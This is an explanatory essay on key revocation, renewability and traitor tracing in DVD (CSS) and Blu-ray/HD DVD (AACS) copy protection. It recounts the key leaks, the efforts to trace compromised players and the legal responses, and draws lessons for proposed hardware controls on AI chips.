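# Key revocation and renewability in copy protection and trusted computing, and their lessons for AI chip governance

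## What revocation and renewability mean, and why rules in hardware need them

Copy protection and trusted computing both build a rule into a device that will be held by someone who may want to break it. A DVD player decrypts a film so that its owner can watch it, but should not let the owner copy it. A secure processor in a rented server should hide a customer's data even from the company that owns the server. In both cases, whoever has the strongest motive to break the rule also has the machine and can use all their available time and tools to attack it. Anderson (2020) wrote in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, that the owner of the PC is the "enemy" from the content vendor's viewpoint.

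Designers who use revocation and renewability assume that some devices will be broken, and they plan for what happens next. Revocation means cancelling a key or device so that the system no longer accepts it. Renewability is the ability to restore protection after a break by replacing code, keys or parts in devices already sold. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003), in *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, pointed out that credit cards ran on insecure magnetic stripes, yet the card networks held fraud rates below 0.1 percent because they managed the risk instead of trying to eliminate it. Kocher's firm, Cryptography Research, was selling a copy-protection design based on this idea, so the paper is partly a sales document, but outside critics largely agree with its account of why DVD protection failed.

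### Keys, signatures and attestation

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. It is fast, and film discs rely on it. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The holder can also use the private key to make a digital signature, a short value computed from a file. Anyone with the public key can check that value, and the check fails if someone has altered the file.

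Some of these jobs require a secret inside the device, which matters when the device is in hostile hands. A device that only checks signatures needs no secret. Its owner learns nothing useful by reading the public key, but might gain by overwriting it. A device that decrypts films or signs its own statements must contain a secret, which a determined owner may be able to extract. A device key is a secret stored in one device, or one model of player, that lets it take part in the system. A global secret is a single secret that the security of every device depends on.

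Firmware is the low-level software that a manufacturer stores in a device and that runs before anything the user installs. Manufacturers commonly sign it, and the device checks the signature before running it. All such checks start from the device's root of trust, which is fixed hardware, code or a secret that nothing inside the device can check. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, in which a security module called the Secure Enclave ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run.

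An attestation is a device's signed statement about what hardware and software it is running, which lets someone at a distance make such a check. The relying party is whoever uses the attestation to decide whether to trust the device. Google uses such a scheme to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. That is a fairly easy case, since Google both owns the chips and is the relying party. It gets harder when the relying party is a film studio or a government and the owner would prefer it to believe something false. An attestation is reliable only if the key that signs it stays secret. Someone who extracts that key can sign false statements on another machine, and the signatures will pass every check.

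### CSS: a break with no way back

The Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts films on DVD, is an example of a system that cannot recover. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York set out its history in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). Matsushita and Toshiba presented CSS to the film studios in 1996, the studios adopted it, and DVDs went on sale in early 1997. Hundreds of manufacturers took licences to build players.

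Each disc has a disc key that unlocks it. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999), which draws on anonymously posted source code, reports that the disc stores 409 encrypted copies of this key, each encrypted with a different player key. A player holds a small set of player keys and tries them until one decrypts a copy of the disc key. It can then decrypt the film.

The design provided for revocation. If a manufacturer's key leaked, the studios were supposed to be able to master new discs that the key would not open, but two defects made revocation useless.

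One problem was that too many people shared each key. *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), an assessment of the Kocher design by the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators, reports that CSS gave the same keys to every player of a given model. By the time of the New York trial, more than five million American households owned DVD players, so each of the 409 keys served at least 12,000 households on average in the United States alone. Cancelling a key to stop a single thief would have shut out every household that relied on it. Kocher and colleagues thought that consumers would not have tolerated the revocation of a major manufacturer, and that CSS would therefore probably have failed even with sound cryptography.

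Its cryptography was unsound. The keys were 40 bits long, to comply with American export rules, which gives about 1.1 trillion possibilities. Even in the 1990s, an attacker with enough time could try them all. Flaws in the cipher made the attack much faster. Stevenson cut the work to about 2^25 steps, or 34 million, and recovered a disc key in under 18 seconds on an ordinary PC without any player key. He also found that an attacker with one working player key could derive others. Revoking a key therefore would not stop an attacker, who could use another or do without one.

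Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online had publicly broken CSS a few weeks earlier, in late September 1999. They took apart a licensed player's software, found the algorithm and keys, and wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The studios sent warning letters and then sued. They won an injunction against one prominent site, which responded by linking to other copies, nearly five hundred by July 2000. Changing the discs would not have helped either. As Kocher and colleagues put it, nobody could repair CSS without making every DVD player already sold obsolete.

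In *DVD Encryption Broken*, Schneier (1999) drew the broadest lesson: a player must contain the key to play the disc, so a skilled owner can always reach it, and one such person can write a program for everybody else. On this view, better cryptography would only have delayed the break. Kocher and colleagues accepted most of this premise and did not expect any copy-protection system to survive unbroken through the life of a successful format, but they thought delay was still worthwhile. Independent Security Evaluators gave the reason: piracy does most of its financial damage in the first few weeks after a title's release, so a defence that holds for those weeks, and that the studio can renew for the next title, prevents most of the damage. Both positions seem right, but for different goals. Schneier's argument is decisive against a rule that must never fail, but much weaker against one that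 only has to hold for a while and can then be restored.

The commercial damage was also smaller than the technical defeat suggests. Anderson notes that all the studios eventually released their films on DVD and that by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales.

Still, the next generation of designers tried to avoid a repeat. Eight companies, including Disney, IBM and Sony, founded the AACS consortium in 2004 to protect high-definition discs. *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, a technical paper on the system, contrasts it with CSS, which could not revoke users because they shared keys. AACS gives every player its own set of keys, so studios can revoke one player without affecting the others. HDCP, which protects the link between a player and a screen, also supports revocation. Copy protection influenced computer processors too. Intel had built a tool to disguise the code of software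 DVD players, and when attackers defeated it, Anderson writes, the company moved towards trusted hardware and eventually to SGX, which shields areas inside a processor from the rest of the machine. Some of the hardware that people now propose to use for governing AI therefore originated in an effort to stop people copying films.

### Revocation, repair, replacement and rule change

People often describe a system as "updatable" or "renewable" without saying what they can change. At least four different actions hide behind those words.

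Revocation changes who may take part in a system. Eurocrypt, a European pay-television system, gave each subscriber's smartcard its own key. If one card's key turned up in pirate cards, the operator could exclude it by moving all the other subscribers to a new master key. By Anderson's account, this took fewer than fifty broadcast messages for ten million customers. But it did not change the remaining cards, so any flaw that pirates had found in the card was still present in every honest subscriber's copy.

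Repair removes the flaw and leaves the device with its owner. Microsoft's Windows Media system, which controlled music and video playback on PCs, kept its key-handling code in a separate component. After a hack, Microsoft could send out a new version of it through the ordinary Windows update process.

Replacement means discarding the old system and issuing a new one. Pay-television operators originally put their keys in smartcards because swapping a card was far cheaper than swapping a set-top box. Even so, cards cost several dollars per subscriber when subscriptions were usually below $20 a month, and operators did not want to reissue them more than once a year. A set-top box now costs only a few dollars, so operators often solder the card inside and replace the whole box after a hack. For DVD, replacement was the only fix, and it would have meant new players in millions of homes.

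A rule change alters what the device permits, and may be unrelated to a break. In Windows Media, a licence separate from the player set the terms of use, such as how many times the customer could play a song or whether they could burn it to a CD. A shop could offer different terms by issuing different licences, without changing the software. CSS had no such licence. Its policy was part of the player, and any device with valid keys could decrypt every disc valid in its region.

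A system can have any one of these without the others. AACS on its own can revoke a player but cannot repair it. Independent Security Evaluators identified the problem this creates before the first discs went on sale. If an attack works on every unit of a model, the attacker can buy another unit after each revocation, and the studios must either tolerate this or revoke the whole model, including units that belong to honest owners. Conversely, a device may accept new firmware but contain a signing key that nobody can change. If that key is stolen, an update can fix the vulnerability, but the key keeps working until relying parties stop accepting it.

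### Why AI chips raise the question

Since 2024 several proposals have sought to put comparable rules into the chips that train and run AI models. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) described a security module that would block a data-centre chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A later CNAS working paper added chips that answer signals from servers in known places, so that officials can calculate the farthest a chip could be from those servers. It also proposed limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that buyers cannot build a cluster for training the most advanced models. The owner of such a chip might be a smuggler or a company backed by a government, and CNAS acknowledged that commercial versions of these security features do not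 usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. The chips also stay in use for years, during which attackers may find a flaw or the rule itself may go out of date.

### Five questions for every case

The consequences of a security break in a disc player, a processor or an AI chip depend on the answers to the same five questions, and CSS did badly on nearly all of them.

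- What secret does the break expose? Schneier spoke of a "global secret" in CSS. Strictly there were 409 player keys, but any one of them opened every disc, so the least careful manufacturer set the level of security for the whole film catalogue.
- Who notices? The studios' trade association learned of DeCSS in October 1999, within weeks, because its makers had published it. A pirate who kept a key private would have been much harder to find, since CSS offered no means of tracing a copied film to the player that had decrypted it.
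- What can the operator cancel? Cancelling single devices is practical, according to Independent Security Evaluators, only if breaks are rare or expensive and the operator knows which device to cancel. CSS could not cancel single devices at all.
- What can the operator repair in devices already sold? In a DVD player, nothing: its security code and its policy were fixed at the time of sale.
- Who bears the cost? Under CSS the manufacturers paid for security and the studios got the benefit. Manufacturers even gained from weakness, because customers liked players that ignored the regional restrictions on discs. Kocher and colleagues report that their firm gave up auditing CSS products because vendors wanted only a document showing that theirs was not the "least secure" on the market. Revocation would have put a further cost on households that had done nothing wrong. Satellite television has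 an easier time of it, as Metzger (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, observed: cancelling a rogue subscriber's unit ruins no stock of discs, and the broadcaster already has a business relationship through which it can send honest subscribers new hardware.

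## Revoking a single device: the key tree in AACS

Giving every player its own keys avoids the weakness of CSS but creates a new problem. A studio presses the same disc for everyone, and the disc has to play in every player except the revoked ones. The studio has no connection to any of these players, and manufacturers will build some of them years after the disc goes on sale. Cryptographers call this problem broadcast encryption. The sender issues one message to a large group and chooses which members can read it. The other members must learn nothing from the message, even if they pool their keys.

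*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) addresses the version of the problem that applies to disc players. A stateless receiver keeps no record of past broadcasts, so it has only its factory keys and the disc being played. Eurocrypt's remedy of moving all the honest subscribers to a new master key fails for these players because one that is switched off would miss the change. Lotspiech worked for IBM, one of the companies behind AACS, and AACS adopted the more efficient of the paper's two methods.

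A usable scheme needs a list of encrypted keys whose length depends on the number of revoked players, not the total number of players. If the disc's key were encrypted separately for each player, the copies would not fit on a single-layer Blu-ray disc. AACS numbers its players with 31 bits, which allows about 2.1 billion of them, and at 16 bytes each the copies would fill 34 gigabytes.

### Eight players, two of them revoked

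Naor and colleagues sort the players into many overlapping groups in advance and give each group a key. To make a disc, the sender picks groups that together contain every player except the revoked ones, and encrypts the disc's key once with each group's key.

Take eight players as the leaves of a binary tree. They join in pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8), the pairs join into a left half and a right half, and the halves join at the root. Suppose pirates have extracted the keys of players 3 and 6.

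In the simpler design, the complete-subtree method, the groups are the branches of the tree: eight single players, four pairs, two halves and the whole. The sender cannot use any branch that contains player 3 or player 6, which rules out the whole tree, both halves and two of the pairs. The largest branches left are {1, 2}, {4}, {5} and {7, 8}, so the disc needs four encrypted copies of its key. In general, revoking r of N players takes at most r log₂(N/r) copies. Each player stores log₂N + 1 keys (four here), one for each branch it belongs to. The method's weakness is that the number of copies still grows with N, so revoking a single player in a tree of 2.1 billion takes 31 copies.

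In the subset-difference method, each group is a branch minus a smaller branch inside it. The left half minus player 3 is {1, 2, 4}, and the right half minus player 6 is {5, 7, 8}. Those two groups cover all six unrevoked players, so two copies of the key are enough.

Finding the groups is mechanical:

1. The sender looks for two revoked players whose branches meet at a junction with no other revoked player below it.
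2. For each of the two branches that meet there, the sender adds the group "branch minus revoked player", unless that group would be empty.
3. That settles everything under the junction, so the sender now treats the junction itself as a single revoked player and repeats the search.
4. When only one revoked item remains, the sender subtracts it from the whole tree.

With r revoked players there are r − 1 of these merges, each adding at most two groups, and the final subtraction adds at most one more, so the total is at most 2r − 1. Revoking players 1 and 3 reaches this limit, because the sender then needs {2}, {4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. The limit depends only on r, so it is the same for eight players as for two billion. The average is lower, about 1.25r in Naor and colleagues' simulations.

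### The one key a player cannot compute

The drawback of this method is that each player belongs to far more groups. In the eight-player tree, each player belongs to 17, counting the group of all eight. In a tree of 2.1 billion players, each would belong to more than eight billion, and no player could store that many keys. Naor and colleagues avoid this problem by making the keys computable from one another.

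For each branch, the licensing body picks a random number, called a label, for the top junction. A one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, then turns each junction's label into three outputs: a label for the left child, a label for the right child, and the key for the group made up of the whole branch except everything from that junction down. Anyone who holds a label can work out all the labels and keys below it, but none above it.

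For each branch it belongs to, a player receives the labels of the positions just off the path from the top of the branch down to its own position. From these it can compute every label in the branch except those on the path. For example, the key for the group "left half minus player 3" comes from the label at player 3's position. Player 4 holds that label directly, and players 1 and 2 can compute it by applying the function once to the label they hold for the pair {3, 4}. Player 3 holds labels for the pair {1, 2} and for player 4, but cannot compute the label at its own position from either. Player 6's labels would not help, since player 6 is outside the left half and has no labels from it.

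Each player lacks one key that all the others can compute. To revoke a player, the sender encrypts the disc's key under the key that player lacks.

In the eight-player tree, each player stores seven keys. In a tree of N players, each stores ½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1. With 2.1 billion players, that is 497 keys, or about 8 kilobytes, against 32 keys under the complete-subtree method. This is a good trade, since a few kilobytes of storage add little to the cost of a player. It is less clear how many keys real players hold. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed AACS, said in a 2007 talk to the Chaos Computer Club that outsiders did not know whether AACS followed the published storage scheme, and that the tree in use might have had only about four million leaves. In a tree of that size, each player would hold 254 keys.

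### From device key to film

AACS LA, which licenses the system and issues its keys, published the specification, *Advanced Access Content System* (2012). AACS uses 128-bit keys throughout and encrypts with AES, a standard public cipher, whereas CSS used a weak secret one. A player decrypts the film in four steps.

1. The player starts from its device keys, the labels it received at the factory, and its 31-bit device number, which marks its place in the tree.
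2. It reads the Media Key Block, a file on the disc that lists the groups AACS LA has chosen. It finds the group it belongs to and derives that group's key, called the processing key.
3. Beside each group, the block holds 16 bytes: the media key, encrypted under that group's processing key. Every unrevoked player arrives at the same media key, whichever group it used.
4. The player combines the media key with the volume identifier, a number pressed into the disc in a way that ordinary recorders cannot copy. The result unlocks the title key, which decrypts the film.

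A revoked player finds no group that includes it, so it cannot get past the second step. It fails because it lacks a number it needs, not because of a "stop" instruction that its owner could remove.

Disc space never limited AACS, because revocation takes up so little of it. Each group takes 21 bytes, five to identify it and 16 for the encrypted key, and AACS LA gives an average of 1.28 groups per revoked device. That comes to about 27 bytes per device, so 10,000 scattered revocations would fit in roughly 270 kilobytes. Naor and colleagues compared their method with the one then used for DVD Audio, which reserved 3 megabytes for its key block. In that space, the older method could revoke about 10,000 devices and theirs about 250,000, partly because a single entry in theirs can revoke a whole contiguous range, such as every device from one manufacturer.

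Stand-alone players also need key conversion data to obtain the media key. PC drives do not read this data, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's talk, so a key stolen from a stand-alone player would not work directly in a copying program on a PC. Software players do not use key conversion data. Their licences rely on regular renewal, on the assumption that someone will eventually extract their keys.

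### Separate lists for drives and programs

A PC splits a player's work between a drive, which reads the disc, and a program called the host, which decrypts the film. AACS LA gives each licensed drive and host a signed certificate containing an ID and a public key. The drive and host check each other's certificates before the drive sends the host the volume identifier.

The Media Key Block also carries two other lists, both signed by AACS LA. Drives use the host revocation list to reject revoked programs, and programs use the drive revocation list to reject revoked drives. Each entry takes 8 bytes and can cover up to 65,536 consecutive IDs. When someone inserts a disc with a newer list, the drive or program checks the signature and copies the list into permanent memory. It must reserve at least 32 kilobytes for this, enough for about 4,000 entries. An older disc cannot replace the stored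 list with an older one. A drive that never goes online can therefore still receive new revocations from the discs its owner inserts.

The lists are weaker than the tree in one respect, because they work only if the device that holds them enforces them. Readers commenting on *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called this explicit revocation, in contrast to implicit revocation, which withholds something the device needs. By then, hobbyists had exploited this weakness by altering the firmware of an HD DVD drive sold for the Xbox 360 console so that it gave out the volume identifier without checking any certificate. (HD DVD was Blu-ray's rival at the time and also used AACS.) AACS LA could have revoked that model of drive, but *AACS Under Attack*, a trade news report from CDRinfo, judged this extremely risky when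 both formats were trying to win over early buyers.

### The keys taken from WinDVD

The first attackers targeted software players. On 26 December 2006 a member of the Doom9 video forum known as muslix64 published a program that could decrypt an HD DVD film if the user supplied that film's key. Forum members soon found such keys in the memory of PCs that were playing the discs, and the first copied film was online by mid-January. AACS LA confirmed the leak on 26 January. CDRinfo reported that AACS LA said the keys came from "one or more" player applications but would not name them.

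These were title keys, the type least useful to an attacker. Princeton CITP pointed out in February that a title key decrypts only one film, so someone has to buy each new disc, then extract and publish its key. A player's device keys can be used to decrypt every disc the player can play.

On 11 February 2007 another Doom9 member, arnezami, published a processing key, which should have been much less useful than a device key but opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. Princeton CITP attributed this to a quirk in how AACS LA had selected the keys for those discs. The tree structure may explain how this could happen, because when few or no players are revoked, one very large group can cover them all, and every player in a group computes the same processing key. A device key from WinDVD, a player program sold by Corel's subsidiary InterVideo, followed on 24 February. In early March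 someone published the private key that a competing program, PowerDVD, used to identify itself to drives.

Schneier (2007), in *More AACS Cracking*, wrote that the interesting thing to watch was how well the two formats' recovery mechanisms would work.

AACS LA could have revoked the leaked keys immediately, but this would have stopped WinDVD from working for honest users too. The specification lets a manufacturer give each device its own set of keys or share one set among many devices. AACS LA's chairman, Michael Ayers, told reporters that each hardware player had a unique set, so revoking one player's keys did not affect the others. Copies of a software player shared a set, so although the key tree could single out one player in two billion, it could not revoke one copy of WinDVD without revoking them all.

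The update therefore came before the revocation. On 6 April 2007, Corel released a new version of WinDVD with new keys and told customers that they had to install it. AACS LA explained that the online update would let manufacturers move their customers to the new keys before new discs carried the revocation. Users had about three months to update, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007). Digital Trends' *Corel Mandates WinDVD Update* reported that some also needed new drive firmware from the drive or PC maker. The change did not affect stand-alone players, and nobody had yet found a problem with their security, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007).

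The first discs to reject the leaked keys went on sale on 22 May, 100 days after arnezami's post. Princeton CITP first attributed the delay to software work. New keys are quick to issue, but Corel also had to restructure the program so that attackers couldn't extract the replacements by repeating the same analysis. A month later, Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) added that player manufacturers were entitled to ninety days' notice before AACS LA cancelled their keys. The notice period accounts for most of the 100 days, so faster programming would not have shortened the delay much.

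Customers who got the new discs a few days early confirmed that the cancelled keys no longer opened them. But on 17 May, five days before the official release, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its commercial copying program, AnyDVD HD, to handle the new discs. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported that users had already tried it on an early copy of *The Matrix Trilogy*. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player earlier and kept it secret until AACS LA had cancelled all the published ones. On 23 May an anonymous commenter posted the new processing key on a Princeton blog, and a week later arnezami confirmed that it worked.

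Princeton CITP wrongly expected later processing keys to open only one disc or a few. The key posted on 23 May worked for the new version of the block, not just for one film. CITP also guessed that attackers would extract keys from the updated software within about three weeks, but the public key took nearly seven. SlySoft's success doesn't show how well the updated software resisted attack, because its key came from another player. The restructured WinDVD may therefore have held up better than the headlines suggested.

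### Discs already sold

A Media Key Block is pressed into the disc, and AACS LA cannot change it afterwards. Every disc sold before 22 May 2007 with the original block still contains the media key encrypted for the original groups, and the leaked processing key will decrypt it for as long as the disc is readable. Revocation could therefore protect only films that the studios had yet to press. By April, according to the Los Angeles Times, hackers had already unlocked more than 100 films on HD DVD and well over 50 on Blu-ray.

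Revocation could, however, stop honest customers from playing older discs. The Los Angeles Times warned that anyone who inserted a new disc without updating WinDVD would be unable to play any of their high-definition films, including the ones they already owned. CDRinfo linked this to host revocation. The drive copies the new list from the disc and then rejects the old program, whichever disc is inserted. This also inconvenienced attackers, whose programs had to get the volume identifier from a drive. But they could still copy old films by using an altered drive or another stolen certificate, and according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's talk, a new stolen host key appeared every few months.

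That left legal action as the only way to protect the existing catalogue. AACS LA sent demand letters to websites that published the processing key, citing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American statute against circumvention tools. It sent one to Google on 17 April. On 1 May the news-sharing site Digg received one and began deleting posts. Its users responded by submitting the key faster than the staff could remove it, until links to it filled the front page. Digg gave in that night, and its founder, Kevin Rose, posted the key himself. By 4 May a web search found almost 700,000 pages with the key.

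AACS LA's letters reminded Healey (2007), in *AACS Diggs a hole*, of the studios' attempt to suppress DeCSS seven years earlier. Freedom to Tinker's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset* and the posts before it argued that the letters were bound to fail for a practical reason. If the studios could not stop people from sharing film files of more than a gigabyte, they had no hope of stopping a 16-byte number, and any tactic that did stop the number would work even better against the films. The blog also argued that publishing the key had made almost no difference to piracy, because there were easier ways to get the films. This seems right, and it makes the letters look worse, because AACS LA made the key famous only three weeks before it would become useless on new releases.

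### Faster key blocks, and keys held in reserve

AACS LA had planned to renew software players' keys every 18 months, according to CDRinfo, but it soon had to work much faster. It raises the Media Key Block's version number each time it changes the revocations, although some versions never appeared on a disc. The next version used after May 2007 was version 4, on the American releases of *Transformers* and *Spider-Man 3*. SlySoft's AnyDVD could bypass it by 30 October. At the end of that year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation concluded that SlySoft was breaking the blocks faster than AACS LA could replace them.

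The following dates are for versions where both the release and the first public sign of a break are on record.

| Version of the key block | First discs | First known break | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 11 February 2007 | about 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | none |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | none |
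| 9 | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | about 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | about 6 months |

The apparent recovery in the last two rows may be partly real, but those rows give the dates when hobbyists announced their results on Doom9. The breaks of versions 3, 7 and 8 came from SlySoft, which sold its program and had good reason to keep its keys secret. SlySoft's paying customers may have waited much less than six months, but anyone who wanted a free program with no company behind it did face the delay.

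AACS LA kept releasing new blocks. Between June 2018 and October 2019 it released one every three to five months, reaching version 72, and by the end of 2022 it had passed version 77. Hobbyists recorded when these later blocks appeared, but mostly not how long each one stayed unbroken.

Princeton CITP argued in April 2007 that the outcome of this contest depends on how quickly attackers react. If they need only a few weeks to extract keys from each new version of the software, AACS LA gains little and might do nearly as well by leaving the leaked keys valid. This may be too harsh if a film earns most of its money in those weeks. But the argument assumes that attackers start work when the new version comes out, and SlySoft showed that they don't have to wait. An attacker can extract keys from several players in advance and release them one at a time, each just after AACS LA has revoked the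 previous one.

Delays in revocation heavily favour an attacker who holds keys in reserve. With ninety days' notice, each key allows at least three more months of copying, so four keys allow about a year without interruption. Princeton CITP estimated that even if AACS LA had negotiated a shorter notice period, mastering and shipping discs would take at least several weeks. A more efficient tree would not change this, because AACS LA can revoke a key only after it has found out which player the key came from.

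## Finding out which device has been compromised

In early 2007 AACS LA needed little investigation to learn which players had been compromised. The attackers described their progress on a public forum, so outsiders knew by January that the leaked title keys came from WinDVD and possibly PowerDVD. When attackers keep quiet, investigators have to identify the compromised device another way, for example by looking for identifying marks in pirated films, as Independent Security Evaluators suggested in 2005.

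Cryptographers call this search traitor tracing. Investigators start from a pirated copy, key or program and work back to at least one of the legitimate devices that helped to make it. The difficulty depends on what the pirates release. If they distribute a program with stolen keys inside it, as the makers of DeCSS did, investigators can get a copy and test it. Pirates may instead release only the decrypted film or the key to it, which *Renewable Traitor Tracing* calls an anonymous attack. Every player normally gets the same film and key from a disc, so neither points to a particular player.

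### Sequence keys

Pressing a different disc for each customer is impractical. Having each player mark the film as it plays is cheaper, but *Renewable Traitor Tracing* points out that nobody can rely on a compromised player to add the mark. AACS therefore puts the variations on the disc itself. At certain points in the film, the disc holds several versions of a clip lasting a second or two, each encrypted under a different key. A player can decrypt only one version at each point. Viewers notice nothing, but a copy of the film shows which versions the player could decrypt. Publishing the keys instead of the film also reveals this, because the keys to those clips differ between players.

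The paper gives an example with 15 such points and 16 versions of each clip. The designers use only 256 of the possible combinations, chosen so that any two differ at 14 of the 15 points. With two-second clips, this adds 450 seconds of video to the disc, just under the eight minutes the studios would allow for a two-hour film.

One pirated film therefore places the player in one of 256 groups. If there are four billion players, that leaves about 16 million possible sources. But AACS LA groups the players differently for the next film, so a second film copied with the same player cuts the number to about 65,000, a third to 256, and a fourth to one. This fits the estimate by Independent Security Evaluators that tracing was unlikely to succeed until an attacker had copied four to six films with one player.

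A player's sequence keys determine its group. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Pre-recorded Video Book* (2012) gives each player 256 of them, one from each column of a table with up to 65,536 rows. Thousands of players may share any one key, so AACS LA cannot cancel it alone without harming honest owners, but no two players have many keys in common. A block on the disc lets a player with an uncompromised key in the first column find the answer immediately, and sends the others on to further columns. Honest players eventually reach a column where their key is still good, but a revoked player never does, because AACS LA has cancelled its key in every column.

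Players that share device keys also share sequence keys. For a program such as WinDVD, a trace would identify the product but not the copy that someone had attacked.

Independent Security Evaluators thought a determined pirate could get around all this fairly cheaply. He could buy a new player every few films, or combine keys from several players. He could also cut out the marked clips, since a film missing 10 to 30 seconds in scattered places may be worth nearly as much as a complete one.

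Tracing also gets harder as AACS LA revokes more players. Pirates can mix a revoked player's sequence keys with those of a player that AACS LA has not yet identified, and the copy may then match an innocent player or one that never existed. *Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection* (Jin and Lotspiech, 2009) estimated that the original system could handle only about 40 compromised devices. The paper's redesign, which AACS adopted in its specification, raised the limit to about 10,000.

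### How much an attacker gives away

Princeton computer scientists Ed Felten and J. Alex Halderman analysed the contest between attackers and AACS LA in Freedom to Tinker's *AACS* series in early 2007. They started from the fact that an attacker who has extracted a player's device keys can choose how much to reveal.

If an attacker publishes a player's device keys, anyone can decrypt every disc on sale, but AACS LA can see which player to revoke. He could instead keep the keys secret and run a website where people upload a disc's header and get back its title key. AACS LA can still identify the player by posing as a customer. It uploads a fake header that only half of all players could decrypt and sees whether the site returns a key. Each such test halves the number of suspects, so 31 tests would be enough to find one player among 2.1 billion.

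Pooling keys from many players makes this kind of search much slower. According to Jin and Lotspiech, tracing a pirate device with 100 sets of keys took about 100 million tests under the original AACS method and about 600 under their redesign. At one minute per test, the original method would take about 190 years and the redesign about ten hours. The attacker Halderman describes has a simpler defence: restricting who can send him requests.

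An attacker reveals the least about which device he has compromised by publishing title keys for discs he chooses. On a disc without sequence keys, the title key is the same whichever player it came from, so publishing it doesn't identify the player. By mid-January 2007, websites claimed to have title keys for about fifty HD DVD films, roughly a third of those that Amazon sold.

Halderman argued that AACS LA might choose not to revoke a player even after identifying it. While the attacker's device keys work, he has a reason to keep them secret. Once AACS LA revokes them, he may as well publish them, letting others decrypt every older disc whose title key had not yet leaked. AACS LA has to weigh protecting those discs against protecting future releases, and an attacker who understands this can publish title keys just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

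Felten modelled the contest mathematically in a post of 18 January in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series. He assumed that encryption adds to a film's revenue mostly in the first L days after release, and that attackers break a new player every C days on average. When attackers use a broken player, they destroy the remaining benefit of encryption for all existing discs, but they also allow AACS LA to revoke that player. If both sides play optimally, the studios keep roughly C/(C + L) of the benefit. If a break takes one month and a film earns its money over three, they keep a quarter. Felten had no good data, but he guessed that C would be measured in weeks and L in months, which would be bad for the studios.

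The answer depends heavily on that guess. One reader pointed out that no film in the top ten for DVD sales at the time had been there more than five weeks, and suggested that L was two or three weeks. If breaking a player takes equally long, the studios keep half their revenue. A participant in the mailing-list discussion of Metzger's question objected that, under the model, all revenue ends when a crack appears, which had not happened with DVDs.

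A more serious problem for this section is that the model assumes AACS LA can identify a player as soon as the attacker uses it. Another reader of Felten's post noted that a secretive pirate needs to break players only as fast as AACS LA can trace them. Suppose he copies one film a week, always with the same player. Even if the discs have sequence keys, he has about a month before AACS LA can identify the player from the fourth film. AACS LA must then give manufacturers ninety days' notice, which gives him another three months. If the discs don't have sequence keys, he can continue indefinitely.

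SlySoft did not behave like Felten's attacker either. In the model, the attacker's best strategy after a revocation is to wait while new discs accumulate and then attack them all. SlySoft used its reserve key at once, presumably because its customers were paying for a program that always worked. Acting so quickly had a drawback, because AACS LA could examine the program to find out which player SlySoft had broken, as Princeton CITP noted. A pirate who sold only copied films would not have given AACS LA a program to examine.

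### Tracing tools that AACS barely used

In a February 2007 post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series, Felten complained that AACS LA made very little use of its tracing tools. He had neither seen nor heard of a disc with sequence keys. All existing discs seemed to use the same 512 processing keys, and each player could compute exactly one of them, so the key that arnezami published narrowed the search to about 0.2 percent of players. If AACS LA had varied the set from disc to disc, arnezami would have had to publish many keys to decrypt them all, and each would have narrowed the search further.

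Readers offered several explanations. One was that there were only two software players to suspect and the attackers were discussing both in public, so AACS LA would have learned nothing new from tracing. One reader said that processing keys exist to distribute the media key, not to trace anyone, and another understood the specification to call for a new key block only when AACS LA had a player to revoke. Ray Cromwell, a regular commenter, thought the organisation was not ready. Tracing requires someone to do it, someone to decide whom to call, and agreement among the studios, manufacturers and AACS LA on what happens next.

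The objection about the two players was correct in February but much weaker by May, when SlySoft produced a key from a player it had not named. By then it was too late to add marked clips to the discs already sold. Cromwell's explanation seems the most plausible for the first releases, though it does not explain why so little changed later. In the forum post *AACS versions and revisions*, mike admin, who develops a disc-copying program, says that no ordinary Blu-ray disc ever used the redesigned tracing system. He is not a neutral source, but he would probably know, because his program has to handle whatever is on the discs.

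He dates the first use of an equivalent system to 22 May 2018, on the Ultra HD editions of *Fury* and *The Patriot*. About a month later, the Russian company Arusoft updated its copying program to handle both discs, according to TorrentFreak's *DeUHD Beats 'New' AACS 2.1 UHD Blu-ray Disc Protection*. Arusoft said that the discs contained extra information for tracking the player and that its program had removed all "redundant data", but some people worried that the copies might still identify their source.

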